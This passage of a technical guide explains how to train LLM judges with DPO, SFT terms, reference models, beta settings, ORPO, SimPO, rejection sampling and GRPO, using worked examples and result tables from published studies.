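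This helps when the judge has misunderstood a comparison, but it also gives mislabelled pairs a lot of influence. As the judge learns from the correct labels, its margin on a mislabelled pair may become negative, and DPO then weights that pair most heavily. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains judges to choose between computer programs, compares this weight with those of other losses. In KTO, a loss that uses single judgments marked good or bad instead of pairs, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. It is equally small at margins of 3 and −3, so a mislabelled judgment loses influence once its margin becomes strongly negative.

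The reference model affects only the weight, because the expression in square brackets, which sets the direction of the update, contains no reference probabilities. A pair can therefore have a satisfactory margin even when both of its judgments move in an undesirable direction.

### The same loss from two different judges

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and each judgment is 200 tokens long. The table shows log-probabilities for one pair under the reference model and under two possible results of training.

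| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −120 | −121 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Judge P | −118 | −125 | +2 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Judge Q | −123 | −130 | −3 | −9 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

For judge P, the margin is $0.1\times(2-(-4))=0.6$, and for judge Q it is $0.1\times(-3-(-9))=0.6$, so the loss is the same for both. But P is about seven times as likely as the reference to write the chosen judgment, while Q is a twentieth as likely. Training has lowered Q's probability of writing either judgment, the rejected one by a larger factor, and has moved that probability to texts outside the pair.

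### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the probability of chosen outputs "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the probability goes to outputs that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced the effect with a training set of one prompt, which asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at worst from 0.85 to 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", it became more likely to answer "Maybe", "No" or "Never".

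The explanation lies in how a language model represents words. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers (a vector) and scores each possible next token by comparing that vector with the token's own. Training on a pair of one-word responses moves the text's vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Whatever the two words have in common cancels out of that difference.

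In a toy example, each word's vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1), which points towards agreement because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No". Each word's score changes by the dot product of its vector with this difference, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1.75 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

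For longer outputs, similarity between the model's internal vectors has the same effect. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors at each position of the chosen and the rejected output:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores differing between groups. The probability of the chosen outputs fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the fall. In pairs with high scores, the rejected output was often longer. This gives developers another reason to watch the lengths of rejected judgments, especially if they count judgments that hit the token limit as wrong.

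In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferred over compliance, but in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on test data.

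These experiments used ordinary assistants, not judges. Displacement should be more common in judges, because two judgments of one comparison discuss the same answers under the same instructions and are therefore likely to be similar. However, it may also do less harm, because a judge can reach the right verdict in many different words. Displacement is harmless if judge Q writes other sound judgments that end in the right verdict, but the loss will not show whether it instead writes judgments that ramble or never reach a verdict. Verdict-only pairs seem safer, because nearly all the probability is already on A and B.

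DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the margin directly. It subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen output is less likely than it was under the reference:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^{+}\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^{-}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^{-}\mid c)}-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^{+}\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

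The penalty is zero for judge P. With $\lambda=5$, judge Q's margin falls from 0.6 to −0.9 and its loss rises from 0.44 to 1.24, so training now strongly favours P.

### Adding an SFT term

A more common remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|j^{+}|}\log\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|j^{+}|$ stops long outputs from dominating. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses this form with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. With 200-token judgments, judge P's total loss is 1.03 and judge Q's is 1.05. The difference is small, but P's loss is consistently lower.

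Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own right and wrong solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with four options (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH). The table shows accuracy in per cent after one round.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
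| SFT on right solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO but rose when the SFT term was added to the loss. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, although it never trained on the rejected ones. Of the three losses, only the combined one raised the probability of the chosen solutions while lowering that of the rejected ones. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, so the SFT term apparently has to be part of the loss during DPO training.

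The SFT term added 11.3 points on GSM8K but only 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Choosing the better of two answers is more like choosing among ARC's four options than like computing a number for GSM8K, so a judge may gain less from the term than a maths model does. Pang and colleagues trained mostly on text from the model itself, and they warn that the term may not be necessary for text from elsewhere.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, explain why the reference model cannot do this alone. In their example, a model has only three possible outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The training data contains one pair, which prefers $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero, however the model divides the rest between $a$ and $c$, so the model could give $c$ a probability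 of 0.5 even though it is the worst of the three outputs. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss means that the minimum is reached only when $a$ has probability 1. For a judge, $a$ might be a right judgment, $b$ a wrong one, and $c$ a text that never reaches a verdict.

They treat the problem as one of uncertainty. Many reward functions fit a limited set of pairs about equally well, and some of them give high rewards to outputs that the pairs do not cover. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the model that does best when the reward function is chosen adversarially, to fit the data reasonably well but be unfavourable to the model. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to minimising the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on outputs that the data covers well, such as the chosen ones. They also note that $\beta$ only scales the gradient for each pair, whereas the SFT term changes its direction. Like Razin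 and colleagues, they trained assistants in their experiments.

### How strong the SFT term is in practice

The weight on this term ranges from one millionth in Con-J to 0.2 in RISE-Judge and 1 in SFR-Judge, which divides the term by length. These weights are hard to compare without knowing whether each paper sums the term over tokens or averages it.

The DPO and SFT terms can be compared by the size of their gradients with respect to the log-probability of the chosen judgment. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and it starts at 0.05. For a 200-token judgment, an SFT term averaged over tokens with a weight of 1 has a gradient of 1/200, or 0.005. This is a tenth of DPO's at the start, but DPO's shrinks as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 3. The averaged SFT term therefore matters most late in training, when DPO's gradient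 for a pair has become small. At a weight of 0.2, the SFT gradient would be 0.2 if the term were summed over tokens, four times DPO's at the start, and only 0.001 if it were averaged.

With a weight of one millionth, the term's pull is about 50,000 times weaker than DPO's, even if the term is a sum. Con-J nevertheless scored 3.7 points higher in maths with the term than without it. So weak a term seems unlikely to have caused that difference, and the scores in the other two fields barely changed, so chance variation between training runs may explain some of it.

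An SFT term averaged over tokens and given a weight of 1.0 is a reasonable starting point, because it gently counteracts displacement without turning DPO back into SFT. In TRL, an open library for training language models, developers can add it by combining the loss types "sigmoid" and "sft" with weights of 1.0 each, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They should check how their version averages over tokens. An SFT term also trains the model to imitate every flaw in the chosen judgments, including lucky guesses. Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but that filtering out pairs with similar responses raised the refusal rate further.

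### Choosing the reference model

The reference model is nearly always the model that DPO training starts from. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the outputs in the preference pairs. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen outputs and use it as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the distribution that the data came from.

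If a judge already writes usable judgments, the starting model can serve as the reference, as in Con-J. There is a stronger case for using an SFT checkpoint when a teacher wrote the judgments. Suppose the reference gives a teacher's chosen judgment a log-probability of −140 and the judge's own rejected judgment −120. The DPO loss depends only on how much this gap changes. After a shift of 6, the loss is 0.44, as in the earlier table, although the rejected judgment is still far more likely. The two become equally likely only after a shift of 20, when the margin is 2 and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.12. Razin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that DPO can fail to correct a model's ranking of two outputs in this way. SFT on the chosen judgments narrows the initial gap, which leaves less for DPO to close.

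In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B for each comparison, fine-tuned their judges on the best ones, and started DPO from the fine-tuned models. On their test set, SFT raised the consistent accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B judge from 45.2% to 54.1%, and DPO raised it further to 60.0%. For the Qwen3-8B judge, which had written most of the judgments itself, SFT added only 0.2 points and DPO another 9.1. These results fit the argument that SFT helps most when the judgments are unfamiliar to the model, but they don't prove it, because the two models differ in other ways and the experiment didn't test DPO without SFT on either.

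When training runs for several rounds, a developer can keep the original reference model or replace it each round with the judge from the previous one. Pang and colleagues replaced it each round, and their model's GSM8K scores after the four rounds were 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the score only to 74.8, so extra rounds helped more than extra data. Pang and colleagues did not test a fixed reference for comparison.

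Replacing the reference resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. The judge can then improve further on pairs it had stopped learning from, but it can also drift without limit from the original model, because the loss in each round measures only the change since the last replacement. If each round shifts the gap between the two judgments in a typical pair by 6, four rounds can shift it by 24. Developers who replace the reference should therefore compare the judge with the original model on a fixed test set after each round.

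With LoRA, developers can save memory by switching off the added weights to compute the reference probabilities. But if the SFT stage also used LoRA, switching off all the added weights restores the model from before SFT instead of the intended reference. Developers can avoid this mistake by merging the SFT changes into the main weights before starting DPO.

### Setting beta

In the original problem, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. It restrains judges less than this suggests because of how developers label judgment pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the worse output is sometimes preferred. But the program that labels judgment pairs always marks the right verdict as preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite distance from the reference. Training stops because the pairs' weights in the gradient shrink towards zero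 or because the developer ends it.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the judge move further before that happens. The table shows how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has to shift before a pair's weight falls to 0.1. The last column applies this to a verdict-only pair, for a judge that started undecided between A and B.

| Beta | Shift in the gap | Probability of the right letter |
|---|---|---|
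| 1.0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 22 | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 44 | almost 100% |

If $\beta$ is too large, the weights on the preference pairs shrink after small changes to the judge, and it stays close to its starting point. If $\beta$ is too small, the weights barely shrink, and the judge may keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected outputs even as its text becomes less fluent or its format incorrect.

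The right value also depends on the length of the output, because $\beta$ applies to whole judgments. A shift of 22 changes each token only slightly when it is spread over hundreds of them, but it is enormous on a single letter. At $\beta=0.1$, a verdict-only judge that started undecided would give the right letter a probability of 99.8% at a margin of just 0.6. The loss would still be 0.44, which would suggest that training has only just begun. A developer who mixes verdict-only pairs with full judgments at this $\beta$ should expect very confident verdicts, and should check whether that confidence is justified before using the probabilities as scores.

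Most recent work uses a β of 0.1. Sun and colleagues and Qin and colleagues use it for both DPO and KTO, but neither paper reports a comparison with other values. Pang and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and also chose 0.1, but they were training a model to solve problems. So 0.1 is a sensible first choice for full judgments, but the evidence for it comes from other tasks, and trying one larger and one smaller value takes little work compared with collecting the data.

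When the loss includes an SFT term with a fixed weight, changing $\beta$ also changes the balance between the SFT and DPO terms. DPO's initial gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the SFT term ten times stronger relative to the DPO term at the start of training. Liu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the SFT term's weight by $\beta$.

### Losses without a reference model

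Computing reference probabilities takes memory or an extra pass over the data. Two well-known losses do without them. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines the SFT loss with a comparison of odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\frac{1}{|j^{+}|}\log\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p^{+}/(1-p^{+})}{p^{-}/(1-p^{-})}\right)$$

Here $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the average probabilities per token of the two judgments, calculated as $\pi_\theta(j\mid c)^{1/|j|}$. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) compares average log-probabilities and demands that the chosen judgment lead by at least a target $\gamma$:

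$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|j^{+}|}\log\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)-\frac{\beta}{|j^{-}|}\log\pi_\theta(j^{-}\mid c)-\gamma\right)$$

With 200 tokens in each judgment, judge P's average log-probabilities per token are −0.59 for the chosen judgment and −0.625 for the rejected one, and judge Q's are −0.615 and −0.65. The gap is 0.035 for both judges, so SimPO gives them the same loss and does not protect against displacement. ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$, the setting that Qin and colleagues chose, gives P a loss of 0.66 and Q a loss of 0.68. The SFT term accounts for almost all of that difference and for most of the total loss.

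ORPO is therefore closer to SFT with a mild penalty on wrong judgments than to DPO without a reference model. It suits a developer who would otherwise run SFT and DPO as separate stages. SimPO divides a judgment's log-probability by its length, which should help when chosen and rejected judgments differ in length, because each extra token lowers the total. DPO partly handles this by subtracting the reference model's log-probability of the same text. But SimPO has neither a reference model nor an SFT term to limit how far training moves the judge, so it depends heavily on a low learning rate and early stopping.

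### What restrains rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no reference term either, yet it usually moves a judge less than DPO does. The main reason is that the training text comes from the judge itself. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on a comparison, the judgments that pass the filter follow the judge's own distribution with the wrong ones removed. A model that matched this distribution exactly would have a divergence from the original judge of

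$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{j\,\text{right}}\frac{\pi(j\mid c)}{p}\,\log\frac{\pi(j\mid c)/p}{\pi(j\mid c)}=\log\frac{1}{p}$$

This is 0.36 when the judge is right 70% of the time and 2.3 when it is right 10% of the time. A comparison changes the judge less when the judge already gets it right more often.

The limit applies only if the model learns the distribution instead of memorising individual texts. With one kept judgment per comparison, a model trained for many epochs, or passes through the data, can learn the exact wording of each judgment, so developers use few epochs. Sun and colleagues used one for SFT and three for DPO. The limit doesn't hold for a teacher's judgments, which may be very unlikely under the judge's own distribution.

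Small changes to the model's weights add up over several rounds of training. Restarting from the original model each round prevents this, while training on fresh comparisons, as in FARE, limits it less strictly. Mixing in general instruction data, as DeepSeek-GRM does, helps preserve the model's other abilities.

LoRA restricts what training can change by replacing the full update of a weight matrix with a low-rank one, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, the setting in *JURIST*, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. But training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, as the rise in QwQ's unusable outputs showed. The learning rate also matters, and Sun and colleagues list 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO.

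### Signs of trouble in a training log

A falling DPO loss shows only that the margins are growing. It helps to also log the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, the share of pairs with a positive margin, and, every few hundred steps, how well the judge does when it writes new judgments of held-out comparisons.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO loss does not start near 0.693 | The reference differs from the starting model, or the two received different prompts | LoRA settings, prompt template |
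| The chosen log-ratio falls steadily | Likelihood displacement | New judgments; similarity within pairs; a stronger SFT term |
| Chosen and rejected log-ratios rise together | The SFT term outweighs DPO | The weight of the term, and whether it is a sum or an average |
| Nearly all margins turn positive within a few steps | Length, style or source reveals which judgment was chosen | Average lengths and sources of the two groups |
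| Margins grow but held-out accuracy does not | The judge is learning wording, or memorising pairs | An earlier checkpoint; fewer epochs |
| New judgments grow longer or lack a verdict | Probability has moved to text outside the pairs | Token limit; treatment of cut-off judgments; a larger beta |

Training does not have to stop when the chosen log-ratio falls. If new judgments still reach the right verdicts for good reasons, the judge has probably moved to other acceptable wording. If the share of unreadable verdicts is rising, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint even if the loss is still improving. Pang and colleagues chose when to stop by measuring accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. A judge's developer can do the same with labelled comparisons, preferably showing each pair in both orders, since the loss does not show whether the judge has begun to favour one position.

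## Choosing between rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning

Published judges usually differ in starting model, data and training method, so we can't tell from their benchmark scores which method works best. A few experiments hold the data and starting model fixed. In these, DPO did better than fine-tuning on correct judgments alone, and in one comparison reinforcement learning did better than DPO, mainly for small judges.

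### Reinforcement learning with a verdict reward

Rejection sampling and DPO usually work from a stored batch of judgments, which grows stale as training changes the judge. In online reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new judgments throughout training, and each update uses recent ones. A popular version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For a judge, it works as follows:

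1. The judge writes a group of judgments of one comparison.
2. A program gives each judgment a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's advantage, $A_i$.
4. The update raises the log-probability of judgments with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to $A_i$. Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the judge near a reference model.

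$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge writes five judgments and four are right. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right judgment has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one has −2. If only one is right, it has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

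### What the methods have in common

Rejection sampling never shows the judge its mistakes, while DPO and GRPO do. That sounds like a basic difference, but on average all three methods start by pushing the judge in the same direction. Let $p$ be the judge's chance of a right verdict on a comparison, and let $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of a right verdict. If the judge samples its own judgments at a temperature of 1 and serves as its own reference model, the average first update from one comparison is

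$$\begin{aligned}\text{rejection sampling, keeping all right judgments of } K:&\quad K\,\nabla p = K\,p(1-p)\,\nabla s\\ \text{DPO, per pair}:&\quad \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)\big]=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla s\\ \text{GRPO, per judgment in a large group}:&\quad \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\nabla s\end{aligned}$$

Each line is a positive multiple of $\nabla s$, so each method raises the log-odds of the right verdict.

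The methods differ in how noisy a single update is. If a judge always gets a comparison right, the average update from that comparison is zero under every method. DPO and GRPO make no update at all, because DPO has no wrong judgment to pair with a right one and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Rejection sampling still fine-tunes the judge on whichever judgments it happened to write, so the judge learns their wording. Rejection sampling has the same problem on harder comparisons. Right and wrong judgments share most of their phrasing, and DPO and GRPO largely cancel its effect by raising the probability of right judgments and lowering that of wrong ones.

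The methods also weight comparisons differently. The table gives the multiplier on $\nabla s$ without constants, so the numbers are only comparable within a column. The column for keeping one judgment assumes many samples.

| Chance of a right verdict | Rejection sampling, all kept | Rejection sampling, one kept | DPO, all pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
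| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Mislabelled comparisons tend to fall in the top row along with the hard ones, so a developer who doubts the labels might prefer to keep every correct judgment.

These averages hold only for the first update, because after that the judge differs from the model that wrote the stored judgments. Rejection sampling keeps raising the probability of the same texts, DPO reduces the weight of pairs it has already separated, and GRPO collects new judgments. We can't determine from theory how much this matters, so the choice has to be based on experiments.

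### Fine-tuning on right judgments against DPO

Mahan and colleagues compared rejection sampling with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They split each dataset into three parts and ran one round of training on each, using judgments from the latest version of the judge. Training for STaR-SFT used only judgments with correct verdicts, while training for STaR-DPO also used those with incorrect verdicts. For comparison, they trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model and a judge that outputs a verdict without a rationale.

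UltraFeedback contains general requests, and UltraInteract contains maths, code and logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For judges that write rationales, the verdicts are decided by majority vote.

| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | not given |
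| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| SFT on verdicts only | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Scalar model | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |

On general requests, three rounds of rejection sampling changed almost nothing, while DPO caught up with the scalar model. On reasoning, rejection sampling gained 11 points and DPO gained 21. One round of DPO beat three rounds of rejection sampling on both datasets, scoring 71.3 on UltraFeedback and 86.5 on UltraInteract.

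DPO's advantage over the scalar model appears on unfamiliar data. STaR-DPO matched the scalar model on UltraFeedback and trailed it by about four points on UltraInteract, but did much better on RewardBench whichever of the two datasets was used for training. After training on UltraInteract, however, STaR-DPO scored 75.0 on the non-reasoning parts of RewardBench, below the untrained judge's 78.0.

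The paper gives the untrained judge's RewardBench score as both 75.2 and 77.8, so rejection sampling on UltraFeedback either raised it by about two points or lowered it slightly. The round-by-round results also list STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback at 73.6, not 73.9. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

The learning rate is a more serious concern. Mahan and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for both methods, which is normal for DPO but often low for SFT. They fine-tuned another judge at 20 times that rate, on rationales written with the label as a hint, and it reached 73.2 on UltraFeedback. STaR-SFT may therefore have learned too slowly, but this result doesn't prove it, because the rationales also differed. Con-J's comparison of SFT with DPO has the same weakness.

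The verdict-only judge also learned by SFT from the same labels, yet it beat STaR-SFT by about six points on UltraFeedback and 14 on UltraInteract. This complicates the case against SFT, which can evidently teach a judge these preferences when the output is a single letter. Raising the probability of A then has to lower the probability of B, so the loss contrasts the two verdicts much as DPO would. But the verdict-only judge was much weaker on unfamiliar reasoning, so a developer who needs a broad judge still has reason to train it to write rationales.

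### A legal study with a different kind of SFT

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, report a much larger gap. They trained Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, on 2,540 pairs of answers to legal and general questions about supplied documents. The better answer in each pair stays within the evidence, or is a refusal if there isn't enough evidence to answer.

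| Test | Comparisons | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General documents | 373 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 72.7 |
| Legal documents | 156 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 91.7 |

SFT added 3.5 and 1.9 points, and DPO added 15.9 and 35.3. The data, starting model, learning rate and number of epochs were the same for both methods, which makes this look like the cleanest comparison available. However, the model in it writes no judgments. It reads one answer at a time, and the test counts a comparison as right if the model gives the better answer a higher log-probability than the worse one. (On the legal test, they divide by length first.)

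The SFT baseline learned from the preferred answers. In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the preferred answer is no, because the document says only that the court may do so. SFT trained the model to write that reply, but not to compare it with a worse one. DPO trained the difference in log-probability between the better and worse answers, which is what the test measures. Franzone and colleagues explain the gap between SFT and DPO this way. Their explanation is good, but it means the study is evidence about training a chat model to score answers. It doesn't test rejection sampling for judge models, where SFT would train on written assessments.

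The baseline is also at a disadvantage because its SFT loss, as the paper writes it, averages over the prompt as well as the answer, and the legal prompts contain ten retrieved passages. If a prompt has 900 tokens and the answer has 90, only one in eleven loss terms concerns the answer.

The legal test may also overstate the benefit of DPO. Franzone and colleagues had Ministral rewrite the shorter answer in pairs where one answer declined to reply, so that length would not reveal the label. These pairs make up 138 of the 156 in the test. The training pairs were rewritten in the same way, so the model could have learned to recognise rewritten text. On a larger set of legal comparisons, DPO raised accuracy from 59.3 to 61.9 with the original legal pairs and to 81.8 with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the pairs therefore made more difference than switching from SFT to DPO did on the general test.

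### EvalPlanner: DPO over plans and their execution

Saha and colleagues' method, EvalPlanner, trains a judge to write a plan for evaluating answers to a request, then apply it to two answers and give a verdict. In one example, the request asks for only a restaurant's name and type. The plan is to check that both are present, check them against the text and look for anything extra. The judge then finds that answer A adds a location and a price range, and chooses B.

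The training runs in stages:

1. For each comparison, the model writes five plans from the request alone, without seeing the answers. It then carries out each plan eight times, four times in each order of the answers, which gives 40 judgments.
2. SFT trains the model on one right judgment for each of 5,000 comparisons, mainly to teach the format.
3. DPO trains the resulting judge on pairs of right and wrong judgments of those 5,000 comparisons.
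4. The new judge writes plans and judgments for about 17,000 fresh comparisons, and DPO trains it again.

Besides altered-instruction comparisons, the training data includes pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems.

The two judgments in a pair share the same plan, according to the formula in the paper, and differ only in how the model carried it out. This has a consequence that Saha and colleagues don't discuss. Write $c$ for the comparison, $z$ for the plan, and $e^{+}$ and $e^{-}$ for the right and wrong executions with their verdicts. Then

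$$\log\pi(z,e^{+}\mid c)-\log\pi(z,e^{-}\mid c)=\log\pi(e^{+}\mid c,z)-\log\pi(e^{-}\mid c,z)$$

When both judgments in a pair follow the same plan, the plan's probability cancels out of the DPO loss, so DPO never compares a good plan with a bad one. Plans can still change, because SFT trains the model on them and the model uses the same weights to generate plans and judgments. But a developer who wants DPO to improve the plans directly should also pair a right judgment under one plan with a wrong judgment under another.

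In a smaller experiment with 2,500 maths requests, Saha and colleagues measured what each stage added for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Before this training, the model scored 84.0 on RewardBench. It scored 86.2 after SFT on verdicts alone, 86.8 after SFT on full judgments, and 90.5 after SFT followed by DPO.

The DPO judge had more training than the SFT judge and learned from many judgments of each comparison instead of one. The number of judgments explains part of the gap. With three plans and four executions, DPO scored 88.8, still two points above SFT. The kind of plan mattered about as much as the SFT stage. The score was 86.8 when the model could structure its plans freely and 83.9, no better than the untrained model, when the plans had to be lists of criteria.

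Another experiment separates the effect of more data from that of more rounds. One round of DPO on 5,000 comparisons gave 92.3, and one round on 22,000 gave 92.5. Splitting the same 22,000 into two rounds, with new judgments for the second, gave 93.9. The new judgments helped more than the fourfold increase in data did, which suggests that sampling new judgments more often might help further.

### J1: the same comparisons, trained online

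Whitehouse and colleagues, who include several of EvalPlanner's developers, trained their J1 judges with GRPO on the same synthetic comparisons, without an SFT stage. The judge wrote five judgments of each comparison in each order at a temperature of 1, and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The team started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared the results with EvalPlanner judges based on the same models.

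FollowBenchEval, one of the tests, has 205 comparisons in which only one answer meets every constraint in the request. Both FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench measure consistent accuracy.

| Test | 8B untrained | 8B DPO | 8B GRPO | 70B untrained | 70B DPO | 70B GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
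| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

GRPO leads on all six tests at 8B, by an average of 5.6 points. At 70B it leads on five, and its average lead across all six is 1.8 points. The small DPO judge did worse than the untrained model on three tests, despite gaining 13.5 points on RewardBench.

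The two methods also used different prompts, but this doesn't explain the gap. EvalPlanner prompts the judge to write a plan, while J1 by default prompts it only to think. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another 8B judge with GRPO and an EvalPlanner-style prompt, and it averaged 61.7 over the six tests, compared with 61.5 for the judge trained with the default prompt.

Other differences are harder to rule out. Saha and colleagues trained only 70B judges in their original paper, so their DPO settings may not suit an 8B model. Whitehouse and colleagues also chose their final models by RewardBench score, which slightly favours J1 in that row, though DPO still scored higher there at 70B.

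One ablation gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. It trained the 8B judge with a negative reward for wrong verdicts instead of zero. In standard GRPO, this should make no difference, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any two reward values. Yet FollowBenchEval fell from 48.3 to 42.0, RM-Bench fell by 2.6 points and JudgeBench rose by 2.9. Most of the gaps at 70B are no larger than these. PPE correctness is an exception, with 12,700 comparisons and a change of only 0.1 points in the ablation. GRPO leads there by 2.7 points at 70B and 6.2 at 8B. Its 11.8-point lead on JudgeBench at 8B is also too large to dismiss as chance.

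GRPO also seems to depend less than DPO on a reference model. Without the KL penalty, the 8B judge's average fell only from 61.5 to 60.9, with most of the drop on RM-Bench, and Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 70B judge without the penalty. Likelihood displacement, which doesn't show up in the DPO loss, may be one reason. If a judge starts to ramble during GRPO, some of that text will appear in its next group of samples, and judgments without a correct verdict will get no reward.

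GRPO makes the training run more complicated, because the same system has to alternate between generating judgments and updating the model. Whitehouse and colleagues used 8 A100 GPUs to train the small J1 judge and 64 to train the large one. GRPO doesn't necessarily need more judgments, since J1 generated ten per comparison on each pass through the data and EvalPlanner generated 40. But EvalPlanner could generate its judgments in advance, on whatever hardware was available.

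### Why rejection sampling worked for FARE

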